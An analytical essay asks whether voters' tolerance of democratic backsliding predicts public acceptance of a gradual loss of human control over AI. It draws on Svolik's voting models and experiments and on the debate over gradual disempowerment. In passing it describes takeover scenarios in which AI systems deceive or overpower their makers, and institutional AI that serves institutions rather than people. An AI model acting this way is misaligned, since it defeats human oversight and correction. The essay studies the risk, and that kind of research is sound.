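# How tolerating partisan norm-breaking differs from accepting lost human control over AI

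## The two cases and the argument that links them

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic rules and institutions, usually by an elected government and mostly by legal means. For example, parliament abolishes term limits, loyal judges replace uncooperative ones, or the president gains powers that the legislature used to hold. Elections continue throughout, so voters could stop the process by removing the incumbent (the person or party in office). In several countries, voters had years to do so and did not.

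Loss of human control over AI is a decline in people's ability to direct, check or reverse the actions of AI systems and of the institutions that rely on them. Some researchers expect that such a loss would also come in small steps, as firms, governments and private individuals let software make decisions that people used to make. Voters who say they value democracy have kept in office governments that dismantled it, so perhaps people who say they want humans in charge will also accept a gradual loss of control. This forecast is useful only if the two cases have similar causes, and political scientists have a fairly precise account of the causes for the voters, at least.

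### The price of punishing one's own side

In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) asks why voters who say they are committed to democracy support leaders who subvert it. His main cases are Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. All three kept broad support while weakening the checks on their own power, typically with double-digit leads over their main competitors.

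Voters who tolerated these measures had time to notice them, and surveys suggest that they cared about democracy. The measures come one by one, through proper procedure, and few of them alone break a core democratic principle outright, but they add up in public over several elections. When Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom worldwide, downgraded Turkey to Not Free in 2018, Erdoğan had led the country for more than a decade. Orbán had governed for two terms before Hungary's downgrade to Partly Free in 2019. Opposition parties and journalists had spent those years criticising both men for such measures. In surveys, large majorities in Turkey and Venezuela professed a commitment to democracy both before and after their leaders had undermined it.

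Neither rejection is conclusive. People who had a chance to see the erosion may not have noticed it, and Svolik himself later argues that surveys of this kind overstate people's commitment because everyone knows the respectable answer. His experiments are less open to both objections.

His own explanation is that voters who punish their own side must give up other things they want. Voters choose between whole bundles of policies and leaders. A supporter of Erdoğan who dislikes what is happening to the courts can act on that dislike only by helping to elect a party whose policies and leaders he may detest. Polarization, the division of an electorate into camps that want very different things, widens the gap between the bundles, so voters give up more by punishing their own side. The explanation therefore depends on a rival whose victory people fear enough to excuse their own side's conduct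 (the opposing side, for short). Without that rival, a voter who cares about the courts could simply vote to protect them.

Svolik finds the same pattern in a March 1966 Gallup poll that the democratic theorist Robert Dahl had discussed. The poll asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad for the government to ban the Peronists from future elections. Commitment to democracy generally rises with education, in Argentina as elsewhere, yet the most educated Argentines were the least likely to oppose the ban. They were also richer, and Peronism stood for redistribution. Svolik interprets this to mean that they valued democracy, but less than their money.

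This tolerance need not be permanent. Svolik's description of Hungary applies to 2019, and Orbán lost office in April 2026 after sixteen years. *Gábor Attila Tóth and Ellen Hinsey in Dialogue* discusses the system he left behind, in which parliament had been reduced to passing government bills and emergency rule had become permanent. Whatever caused his defeat, voters were still able to remove him in an election.

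### What the voters would give up, in numbers

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, turn the idea of a price into a formula and then measure it. For a single policy issue, voter $i$'s payoff from candidate $j$ is

$$u_i = -\alpha (x_i - x_j)^2 - \delta M_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's favourite policy on the issue and $x_j$ is the candidate's platform, so the first term is a loss that grows with the square of the distance between them. The weight $\alpha$ is how much the voter cares about the issue. $M_j$ (for "manipulation") measures how undemocratic the candidate's position is, and $\delta$ is the weight voters put on fair democratic competition. With several issues, the first term becomes a sum over them.

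Nobody in this model dislikes democracy. Every voter has the same positive $\delta$ and would rather have a candidate with a lower $M$. Many of them vote for the violator anyway. Suppose candidate 1 stands to the right of candidate 2 and takes an undemocratic position ($M_1 = 1$), while candidate 2 does not ($M_2 = 0$). Setting the two payoffs equal gives the voter who is exactly torn between them:

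$$x_s = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2\alpha(x_1 - x_2)}$$

The first part is the midpoint between the platforms, where the electorate would split if neither candidate violated democratic norms. The second part is how far candidate 1's violation shifts that split into candidate 1's side. Graham and Svolik illustrate the model with $\alpha = 8$, $\delta = 2$ and platforms at 0.2 and −0.2, which makes the shift about 0.31. With platforms at 0.4 and −0.4, it falls to about 0.16. Voters care about democracy as much as before, but the range of positions at which they would abandon candidate 1 over the violation is half as wide.

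Graham and Svolik tested this in August and September 2018 by asking 1,691 American voters to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature, sixteen pairs each. Each profile gave the candidate's age, gender, race, profession, experience and party, one economic and one social policy, and one further line about conduct. In the control pairs, that line was routine for both candidates, such as service on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In the treatment pairs, one candidate's line described norm-breaking, a politician's breach of a democratic principle such as fair elections, civil liberties or checks and balances. For example, one candidate said that a governor of his own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Graham and Svolik assigned these lines at random, so a systematic gap between treatment and control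 votes comes only from the norm-breaking.

The wording was neutral, and the candidates committed the partial, deniable violations that make up backsliding. Respondents still recognized these practices as undemocratic, since the vast majority had rated them that way one to three weeks earlier.

Norm-breaking cut a candidate's vote share from 50.0% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. That average includes many pairings that are rare in American politics, such as two Democrats, or a Republican to the left of a Democrat. When Graham and Svolik keep only contests between a Democrat and a Republican with different platforms, and with the Republican to the right on both policies, the loss shrinks to 3.5 points, which would change the result in few seats.

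Party loyalty is easiest to see when voters' own candidate breaks a norm. In contests between the parties where neither candidate broke a norm, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. That share fell to 54.8% when their candidate broke one, a loss of 13.1% of the original supporters. Graham and Svolik also estimate that voters punish a violation by their own party's candidate about half as severely as the same violation by the other party's.

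Centrists punished norm-breaking at about four times the rate of extremists. In a simulated electorate of people who saw little policy difference between the two candidates, the violator lost 12.9 points; among people who strongly preferred one candidate's policies, the violator lost 3.0 points. The second estimate is noisy (its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.1 to 11.1), so the multiple of four is rough. Graham and Svolik define a centrist by where a voter stands between two particular candidates. Platforms varied at random, so the same respondent could be a centrist for one pair and an extremist for the next, depending on what was at stake. Svolik adds that strong partisans, asked directly, profess to value democracy at least as much as moderates do. The evidence fits an explanation based on the policies voters would give up by punishing a violator much better than one based on how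 committed they are to democracy.

One result fits poorly with the idea that voters trade democracy for policy. Under the formula, every voter should pick the more democratic candidate when the platforms coincide, because no policy difference offsets $\delta M$. In the experiment, when the candidates' policies were the same or their differences cancelled out, 15.9% of respondents deserted the violator, which is above the average but far from everyone. The full model does add random noise to each choice, and the party labels still differed in many of those pairs. Contests within one party gave a similar result. The violator lost 13.3 points there, against 10.4 in contests between parties, so removing the disliked alternative increases the penalty, but not by much.

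Voters give up nothing in a hypothetical election, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real one in Montana. On the eve of a special election for the US House of Representatives in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, but people who voted on election day knew about the assault. Graham and Svolik compared how each group's Republican vote had shifted since November 2016 in 87 precincts across five counties. Gianforte won, but the assault lost him about 3.6% of the election-day vote. The losses were in moderate precincts; voters in heavily Republican ones did not punish him. An assault is not backsliding, and the sample is small, but the penalty is close to the 3.5 points from the realistic match-ups.

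### Losing control without a takeover

Stories of AI catastrophe have usually been about a takeover. An AI system, or many acting together, becomes far more capable than its makers expected, deceives or overpowers them, and quickly seizes control. These stories have an adversary and a moment when people lose control.

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps. This gradual disempowerment requires no sudden jump in capability and no AI systems that coordinate to seek power. In their account, it happens because machines become more competitive than humans in almost every social function, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship.

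The argument is roughly that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without humans. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and people who are needed can bargain, strike, desert or leave. As AI takes over the work, institutions depend less on people and are under less pressure to look after them. Meanwhile, each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. Suppose a bank lets a model score loan applications, then lets it approve the small ones, then the large ones. Each step is delegation, which means letting an AI system decide or act where a person did before. Each step also adds convenience, which is the time, effort or money that a person saves by delegating. Once the last experienced loan officer has retired, the bank can still switch the model off in principle, but it has no one left who could do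 the job.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same path in its discussion of how people might lose control of AI. In its scenario, managers give way to AI decision-makers simply because a firm that holds back falls behind at once, though no one intends to surrender authority. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares this to kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre.

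Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that "gradual" is relative to the standard takeover scenario. The thesis does not specify a pace of decades, so the comparison with backsliding should not assume one. There is also far more evidence on backsliding, which has happened many times and which researchers can study by polling people who lived through it. Gradual disempowerment is a disputed prediction. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem for people choosing a career, reports disagreement over how serious it is and says it is unclear what anyone could do about it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, but it distinguishes them from sudden scenarios in the same way, by the piecemeal erosion of human influence over key social systems.

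The two cases also differ in who ends up with control. Backsliding moves it from the public to the government, and the government knows it is gaining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses backsliding to show how one party can strengthen its control at another's expense, but adds that control is not always zero-sum, since several parties can lose it at the same time. In a gradual loss of control to AI, ministers and company directors may be losing it along with everyone else.

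### The argument by analogy

Hardly anyone seems to have made the comparison in print. The closest is a passage in Eisenpress's *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Eisenpress notes that Hitler and Putin both came to power through democratic processes and then gradually removed checks and balances, and he thinks AI could take a similar path. He doesn't discuss why the public went along, which is Svolik's whole subject.

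The analogy is easy to confuse with the claim that AI may cause democratic decline. Von Knebel (2026) makes that claim in *Tearing at the Seams*, arguing that governments that no longer need educated workers or large armies have less reason to share power. That could be true even if we could learn nothing about people's tolerance of AI from their tolerance of norm-breaking.

The argument from voters to AI therefore combines the literatures on democratic backsliding and human disempowerment, and it should not be attributed to Svolik or Kulveit. It needs five premises.

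1. **People who sincerely value a principle will give it up when defending it costs them enough of something else.** Graham and Svolik's results support this directly, at least for American voters and democratic norms, and none of the four differences touches it.

2. **Resisting the loss of control over AI carries a comparable cost.** For the voter, the cost is that the opposing side wins. In the extreme this becomes a subversion dilemma, in which each side breaks democratic norms because it expects the other to do so first. The analogy breaks here if AI has no opposing side, since a person who declines to delegate hands no victory to a party she fears. It survives if something else, such as a rival firm or a rival country, fills the role.

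3. **People could hold someone responsible, and decline to.** The incumbent has a name and stands for re-election. Thousands of managers, officials and customers share in a gradual loss of control to AI, most of them without meaning any harm. If nobody is to blame, then nobody is being excused, and "tolerance" is the wrong word for what people are doing. Elections also ease a coordination problem, in which people would resist if enough others did but cannot tell whether they will. Delegation has no polling day.

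4. **People can see the loss while it is happening.** Graham and Svolik's respondents read the violation on the screen, beside the candidate who committed it. The analogy breaks if a loss of control to AI would look like a run of ordinary improvements, because people cannot knowingly trade away something they do not know they are losing.

5. **Convenience holds people to AI as party loyalty holds voters to a party.** Partisans judge their own side more gently and stay with it when it misbehaves. Someone who uses an AI system because it saves an hour a day may feel nothing of the kind, and may drop it the moment it causes trouble or a better one appears. If so, the analogy breaks at this point too.

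If these premises are true, people who say they value human control would accept losing it gradually, much as many voters have accepted democratic backsliding.

Refuting a premise removes this reason for the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Visibility is the plainest example. In the voter's payoff, the penalty $\delta M$ can change a vote only if the voter knows about $M$. Montana's absentee voters filled in their ballots before they had seen the assault, so it could not affect their votes, however much they cared about a free press. People who do not notice that they are losing control over AI would likewise neither have accepted the loss nor be resisting it.

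## The view that people would accept lost control in the same way

The analogy is strongest if party loyalty is only one example of a more general pattern, in which many people who profess a principle drop it when keeping it means giving something up. With AI, people would give up convenience by keeping a task in human hands. If any large enough sacrifice can lead people to drop a principle, it matters much less that there may be no opposing side in the case of AI.

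Svolik uses "partisan interests" broadly, to cover loyalty to a party or leader in some countries and an interest in particular economic and social policies in others. His example of Poland before its 2019 election is largely about material interests. Law and Justice, the governing party, had tried to rewrite the constitution to its own advantage, but it had also presided over high growth and generous welfare programmes, and the opposition could claim neither. A Polish voter could keep supporting Law and Justice for the welfare payments without hating its opponents.

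### A price without a party

Graham and Svolik's formula makes this easier to check. Take their illustration again, with $\alpha = 8$, $\delta = 2$ and platforms at 0.2 and −0.2, and let candidate 1 (at 0.2) be the violator. On policy alone, a voter at position $x_i$ prefers candidate 1 by

$$b = \alpha\left[(x_i - x_2)^2 - (x_i - x_1)^2\right]$$

which comes to $6.4x_i$ with these numbers. For a voter at 0.5, $b$ is 3.2. The violation costs her $\delta M = 2$, so she stays with candidate 1. For a voter at 0.2, $b$ is only 1.28, and she leaves, even though candidate 1's platform is exactly what she wants. Both voters compare $b$ with $\delta M$, and it makes no difference to the comparison where $b$ comes from. Parties matter here because they can make $b$ large.

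The next step is an illustration, and Graham and Svolik did not propose or test it. Replace the policy term with a benefit $b$ from delegation, and let $M$ measure how much control a person loses by delegating, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Delegating is worth $b - \delta M$ to her and keeping the task is worth 0, so she accepts the loss when

$$b > \delta M$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 2 again, and she is deciding what an AI system may do with her money. Letting it pay the bills gives up little control ($M = 0.1$), so she will do it for any benefit above 0.2. Letting it choose her investments gives up more ($M = 0.4$), so the benefit has to exceed 0.8. If the software is mediocre and handing over either task brings a benefit of 0.5, she hands over the bills and keeps the investments. Then a better version raises the benefit to 1, and she hands over the investments too. She still values control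 as much as before, so she would give a pollster the same answer both times.

This is the most worrying part of the argument. A party's appeal goes up and down, but the benefit from delegation should keep growing for as long as AI systems get better and cheaper, and nothing obvious pushes $\delta$ up at the same rate. If $\delta$ and $M$ stay fixed while $b$ keeps rising, $b$ eventually wins for every task. (They may not stay fixed. A more capable system could be harder to check or reverse, which raises $M$, and a few bad accidents could raise $\delta$.)

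The formula gives less support to the idea that small steps lead people to accept something they would have refused all at once. If each of ten steps brings a benefit of 0.3 and a loss of control that counts for 0.2, the total benefit is 3 and the total loss is 2, so a person who accepts each step would have accepted all ten on the first day. If later steps take away more control than earlier ones, someone who foresees this stops partway. Small steps lead her to an outcome she wouldn't have chosen only if she misjudges the later losses, or if the early steps make it harder to stop.

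The inequality is also close to a truism, since people generally accept deals they prefer. It can be used to forecast what they will accept only with evidence that the benefits are often large enough to outweigh the principle, and researchers have some evidence of this for democracy.

### Tolerance without a hated rival

Competence is probably the closest thing a politician has to what AI offers, since people delegate to software largely because it does the job well. Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, ran candidate experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. Respondents saw ten pairs of invented candidates, who varied in competence and in whether they had behaved undemocratically, and rated each candidate from 1 to 5. Competence raised support and undemocratic behaviour lowered it. Respondents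 marked competent candidates down for undemocratic behaviour about as much as they did incompetent ones, but the competent candidates had started higher.

That is consistent with $b - \delta M$, in which the benefit can outweigh the penalty without reducing it. *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)* (Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser, 2023) reanalysed the data from more than 14,000 respondents and found that the benefit did outweigh the penalty. In all five countries, people preferred competent undemocratic candidates to incompetent democratic ones. With the countries pooled, the estimated chance that a respondent was "very unlikely" to support an undemocratic candidate fell from about 0.30 to 0.20 as competence rose. For a democratic candidate, it fell from about 0.26 to 0.16. Respondents were therefore less likely to reject the most competent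 undemocratic candidates outright than the least competent democratic ones.

Brailey and colleagues found that the results held when they dropped the fastest and slowest respondents, and when they used only the first two of each person's ten tasks. The results therefore didn't depend on including those data, but Brailey and colleagues had only the processed data from the same respondents, so they couldn't test whether a new sample would answer the same way. The profiles also included the candidate's party, so partisanship was part of the experiment, though competence had its own effect.

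*Guardians of Democracy or Passive Bystanders?* describes a similar experiment with 1,030 people in Finland, where politics is fairly calm and consensual and satisfaction with democracy is high. Some groups were still willing to condone authoritarian behaviour that benefited them politically.

Other experiments leave out politicians, so no party can win or lose. In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026), people in eight countries chose between societies that varied at random in the respondent's own income, safety, public healthcare and free elections, among other things. The researchers estimate that the average Chinese respondent would give up free elections for a rise in personal income equal to a quarter of the country's average income, while the average American would need a rise equal to twice the US average. Both amounts are finite, as the general pattern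 requires, but few real offers would come close to the American one. Someone who wants that much in exchange for free elections is unlikely to give them up to gain an hour a day.

People seem more willing to give up other parts of democracy than free and fair elections. Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026), in *Elections Without Constraints?*, put similar choices to more than 35,000 people in 32 countries. Respondents consistently prioritized free and fair elections and cared less about limits on executive power, especially when they had to weigh those limits against other benefits. Hungarian voters also punished breaches of electoral fairness most in the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's *How democratically elected politicians get away with autocratizing*. Candidates lost 8.2% of the vote share for those breaches, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% for breaches of checks and balances and of civil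 liberties, though not necessarily in that order.

Hardly anyone will be asked to give up human control over AI entirely. People are more likely to lose an official who can overrule the software, or the right to appeal to a person. These safeguards look more like checks on a government than like elections, and if people value them as little as they value those checks, they will give them up for modest benefits. This argument rests on a resemblance, though, and none of these experiments included questions about AI.

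### People who do not object in the first place

The respondents discussed so far disliked the violation but put up with it for the sake of something else. Many Americans, though, don't seem to dislike it much. *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy*, by Hall, Solomon and Leigh, describes their study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which is based on surveys of over 48,000 Americans between September 2022 and July 2025. Only 8% supported making it harder for their political opponents to vote, but a large share neither supported nor opposed practices like this. Earlier researchers tended to assume that everyone who didn't support such practices was against them.

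The University of Notre Dame's *Why voting 'neither' could harm American democracy* reports that about half the population is neutral towards undemocratic practices, based on three surveys with more than 45,000 respondents in total. The share varies widely by question: Hall and colleagues report up to 52% for some practices, but around 25% when they asked whether politicians should be more loyal to their party than to the Constitution. Nearly two-thirds of Americans supported or were neutral towards at least one undemocratic practice.

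In experiments with hypothetical candidates, only people who explicitly opposed such practices punished candidates for endorsing them. Most neutral respondents voted the same way as the few open supporters. They behaved as if $\delta$ were zero in the formula, in which case any positive benefit is enough. Graham and Svolik assumed that every voter puts the same positive weight on democracy, but these results suggest that a large part of the electorate does not.

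It is less clear what the neutral answer means. When the researchers asked people why they had picked it, some said they were unsure or didn't know enough, others said it depended on the situation, and some were fed up with politics. *The overlooked threat of democratic neutrality in the USA*, a post about the study, lists open questions, including what produces neutrality, how stable it is, and whether political leaders create it or only exploit it. Neutrality also supports a somewhat different argument from the one about trading principles away, because someone who never held a principle isn't trading it away, and her behaviour can't show that sincere principles give way under pressure. But neutrality does make the forecast for AI easier to believe, because views about who should oversee software are probably even less settled than views about polling stations.

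People also differ over what counts as a violation. In *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025) surveyed Poles in the summer of 2021, while Law and Justice was in power, and analysed the answers of 1,979 of them. Respondents first rated how essential nine things were to democracy. Some were liberal, such as civil rights that protect people from the state. Others were majoritarian ("The majority can always overrule the minority") or authoritarian, such as a government that limits freedoms to rule efficiently. Respondents then evaluated twelve pairs of candidates who differed in party, policies, age, gender, and their views on who should select judges and what public media are for.

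In contests between a consistently liberal candidate and a consistently non-liberal one, support for the liberal was about 25% higher among the most liberal respondents than among the least liberal. Party preference accounted for under 4% of the variation in how people understood democracy, so these views did not simply reflect party loyalty. Respondents with weaker liberal views mostly gave less weight to whether a candidate would weaken the courts, rather than preferring candidates who would. People could disagree about control over AI in a similar way. If software makes recommendations and a person approves all of them, someone who thinks human control means a person signing off at the end would see no loss of control, while someone with a different understanding of control might see a large one.

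This evidence also has limits. Wunsch and colleagues could not randomly assign how people understand democracy, so something else may explain part of the link. Their main models account for only about 2 to 6% of the variation in how much weight respondents gave to candidates' democratic positions. Whether a candidate belonged to the respondent's party was still the largest single influence on candidate choice.

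### What large majorities prove

Svolik reports that between 70 and 90% of Venezuelans said in surveys during the 2000s that democracy, whatever its faults, was the best way to run a country. Chávez was weakening the checks on his power at the time. Large majorities now tell pollsters that they want humans to stay in control of AI, but this may not mean that they would resist losing that control.

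Agreeing with a statement, however, doesn't require people to give anything up, so it suggests that $\delta$ is above zero but gives almost no idea of its size. In 2016, Svolik gave a representative sample of Venezuelans a choice that involved a trade-off. A left-wing candidate would keep the electoral commission heavily biased towards the government, and a right-wing candidate would appoint an independent one. Only a narrow majority chose the independent commission, and most people on the left, who would have had to vote against their economic interests to get it, chose the biased one. There is a similar gap in the United States, where the Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* found that more than 80% of Americans called democracy a good system, but fewer than half supported democratic norms consistently across several surveys.

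But majorities like these don't show that people will give in, either. *Humanity's Attitudes about Democracy and Political Leaders* puts the share of the world's population that sees democracy as the best form of government at around 90%. Support this widespread can't do much to distinguish the countries that keep their democracies from those that lose them. Venezuela is a useful warning, but it was picked because its democracy failed, so it is a poor basis for a prediction. The comparison makes the AI polls much less reassuring, but it adds little evidence that people would accept losing control over AI.

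A majority can also be sincere and have no influence. In February 1973, 73% of respondents in Santiago opposed a military government, and seven months later Chile had one. Chileans had little say in the coup, and anyone who resisted risked death, torture or prison, so it would be wrong to say that they tolerated it. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, which found that Americans overwhelmingly endorse democratic norms, concludes that political elites can engage in backsliding without public support. If firms and governments delegate to AI without asking anyone, the majorities for human control may have as little influence as Chile's did, even without military force, and people would lose control without having accepted it.

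### Politicians and tools

One objection to all of this evidence is that choosing a politician differs from choosing a technology. A voter has to accept a leader's policies and conduct together, but someone who uses AI can often accept some parts and refuse others. She can let it draft a letter and read the draft before sending it, which keeps most of $b$ and avoids most of $M$. If she regrets handing over a task, she may be able to take it back the next day, while the voter waits years for another election.

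A defender of the analogy could reply that people weigh benefits against principles whatever they are choosing, and that the experiments with whole societies found a trade-off even though no politicians were involved. It can also be hard to get the benefits of AI while keeping control. Reading every letter takes back some of the time the software saved, and a customer whose bank has handed its loan decisions to a model may have no loan officer to ask for. This is a fair defence of the general pattern, but it doesn't show that the effects are the same size. The penalty for an undemocratic candidate can't be used to estimate $\delta$ for someone deciding whether to check a machine's work. To estimate that, researchers have to offer people real savings in exchange for giving up real control.

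## The view that the differences make correction more likely

Svolik's explanation may also give reason for optimism about AI. If voters fail to defend democracy because they fear a rival party, people without such a rival should defend human control more readily. Someone who wants an official to keep the power to overrule software may have no detested party to keep out of office.

### When the rivals become alike

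Graham and Svolik's payoff formula gives this argument an exact form. As before, a violation by the candidate on the right moves the point where the electorate splits to the right by $\delta / 2\alpha(x_1 - x_2)$. If the candidate on the left breaks the norm instead, the split moves the same distance to the left. Voters between these two points vote against whichever candidate is the violator, so they are the ones who put democracy first. They occupy a segment of length

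$$\frac{\delta}{\alpha(x_1 - x_2)}$$

The gap between the platforms is in the denominator, so the segment grows as the platforms converge.

On a policy scale from 0 to 1, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, platforms at 0.2 and 0.8 give a segment of length 0.2/0.6, or one third of the scale, running from about 0.33 to 0.67. Everyone outside it votes for the nearer candidate, whatever that candidate does to the courts. With platforms at 0.45 and 0.55, the formula gives a length of 2, twice the scale, so every voter is inside the segment. Even a voter at the far right end prefers the right-hand platform by only 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 she loses from a violation.

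If the platforms are identical, any positive $\delta$ is enough. On the reassuring view, a person deciding about AI is in roughly this position. She has no rival to keep out, so even a weak attachment to human control should make her defend it.

The derivation assumes that everyone has the same positive $\delta$ and knows about the violation. Above all, it assumes that keeping control costs nothing else. To see how much depends on this, suppose that a violation also brings every voter a benefit worth $c$, whichever candidate commits it. (This is an addition to Graham and Svolik's model.) The violation now costs each voter only $\delta - c$, and the segment shrinks to

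$$\frac{\delta - c}{\alpha(x_1 - x_2)}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and the platforms close together, the segment still just covers the scale. With $c = 0.25$, it is empty. Worse, half the people on the scale vote for whichever candidate is the violator, compared with about a twelfth when the platforms are far apart. Without a rival, people respond more strongly to whatever else is at stake, which helps human control only if $c$ is smaller than $\delta$. Convenience is a large part of why people delegate to AI, so $c$ is unlikely to be zero.

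Graham and Svolik's own experiment is also a reason for caution, because removing the detested alternative raised the penalty for norm-breaking far less than the formula implies.

### Time to respond

Another reason for optimism is that a gradual loss of control leaves time to fix it. Tom Davidson, who has also studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will fight any response. But people can study a gradual loss as it happens and use AI to help deal with it. Davidson sees this as a reason to leave most of the work on gradual loss until later.

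Losing control over AI gradually may not make correction more likely, since democratic backsliding was also gradual and voters in Hungary took sixteen years to remove Orbán. A defender of the reassuring view can answer that those voters delayed because they disliked the opposition, a reason that would not apply to AI. But time helps only if people can still act at the end of it, and a bank that has lost its last loan officer cannot take lending decisions back from an AI.

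Income raises the same problem. Davidson expects people to keep their economic power even if AI does all the work, because they will own the capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Duvenaud replied that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who live on investments or state payments have less room to recover from a mistake. He also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Another participant in the discussion answered that such investment rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and would concentrate wealth among those allowed to invest.

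Davidson also makes a cultural version of the argument. If AI products exploit people's weaknesses, the people they exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are doing well. This wouldn't require anyone to foresee the harm. He doesn't consider the argument decisive. It works best for harms that fall on some people and spare others, because if everyone loses the ability to check what an AI system does, there is no one better off to copy.

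### Leaders with something to lose

Davidson's other main argument is about the few dozen people he expects to control the dominant states and the leading AI companies. He can't see why they would compete so hard that they lost their own power, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He thinks their situation is probably a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. When the same players play repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating in the next round, so cooperation can last. Coordination also looks easy to him because there are so few players.

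Most of this depends on alignment, which roughly means that AI systems do what the people who deploy them want. Davidson's rough guess, after a couple of days' work on the paper, is that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also doubts that handing decisions to aligned AI is a loss, since a more competent and better-motivated decision-maker could increase people's effective control over events.

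Even if Davidson is right about the leaders, this gives everyone else little reassurance. He accepts that states which no longer need their citizens' labour have less reason to serve them, and he expects power to become much more concentrated. A citizen who can no longer challenge a decision by government software gains little if the president still can. Davidson's argument is mostly about whether *anyone* stays in control, and leaders could protect their own control without restoring the public's.

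Kulveit doubts that even the leaders are safe from disempowerment. In the discussion beneath *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could use the money. It is still named for the king, but he now has little say in the taxes and little use of the money. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who would end up approving whatever they produced. A president could have them built to serve him personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist it.

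Davidson asked why the officeholders wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why an AI system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. These are good questions that Kulveit's tax example leaves unanswered. To address weak oversight, Davidson proposes, in part, giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that such representatives would help only marginally, because states and corporations also pursue goals.

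History gives some support to the doubters. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud describes the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. His other example is the decline of kings, but someone objected in the discussion of Davidson's notes that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II defied it and lost his throne. Later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to the others. The objection seems right, and it makes the example a poor model of gradual loss. It also raises a problem for Davidson, because Charles and James had strong reasons to keep their power and still failed when they tried.

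David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, questioned whether leaders' self-interest reaches far enough into the future. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders take such deals, the others come under pressure to match them, since whoever falls behind today has no power left to protect tomorrow. Cooperation also produces gains that the parties must divide, and no division is obviously correct, so they may all want an agreement and still fail to reach one. (Krueger also objected that Davidson treats the economy, culture and the state separately, though losses in one can cause losses in the others.)

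Davidson did not see why people could never regain control of AI systems if the systems weren't seeking power themselves. Krueger replied that safer systems may perform much worse, so competitors could know how to build them and still use something else.

Truthful advisers might not ensure correction either. One person replied by asking why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers now. Davidson partly conceded the point. He thought AI advisers were less likely to warn people adequately of a much worse future than of their own deaths. This suggests that people would correct the most extreme losses first and might never correct the partial ones.

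Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view. In that scenario, about twenty frontier AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree. They aren't going to die, so their selfish reasons to stop are weak. They also can't easily trust one another's AI. One country's AI could verify that another's will keep a promise only by inspecting all of the other's training data and code, and the second country would refuse for fear of giving away secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought cultural changes as large as the scenario requires were unlikely. His optimistic and pessimistic versions differ partly in how many people have to agree, and nobody knows whether that will be dozens or hundreds.

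### Resistance from below

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects correction to come from the public as well. In *Why do we need social singularity*, he argues that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, and show people looking on passively. Real populations organise, and they act on what they believe a technology will do as well as on what it has done. If many people believe a forecast of lost control, their response could therefore help prevent it. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity" when it is strong enough to change the course of AI development, deployment or governance.

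One of his mechanisms is reactance, people's drive to restore a freedom they think someone has threatened or removed. If an AI system starts to monitor its users and tell them what to do, some may resist the control itself, whether or not the advice is good. Reactance could be a factor missing from the earlier forecast that growing benefits from delegation would eventually outweigh people's attachment to control. In that forecast's terms, $\delta$ would rise as people lost more control, so $b$ would have to grow faster to keep up.

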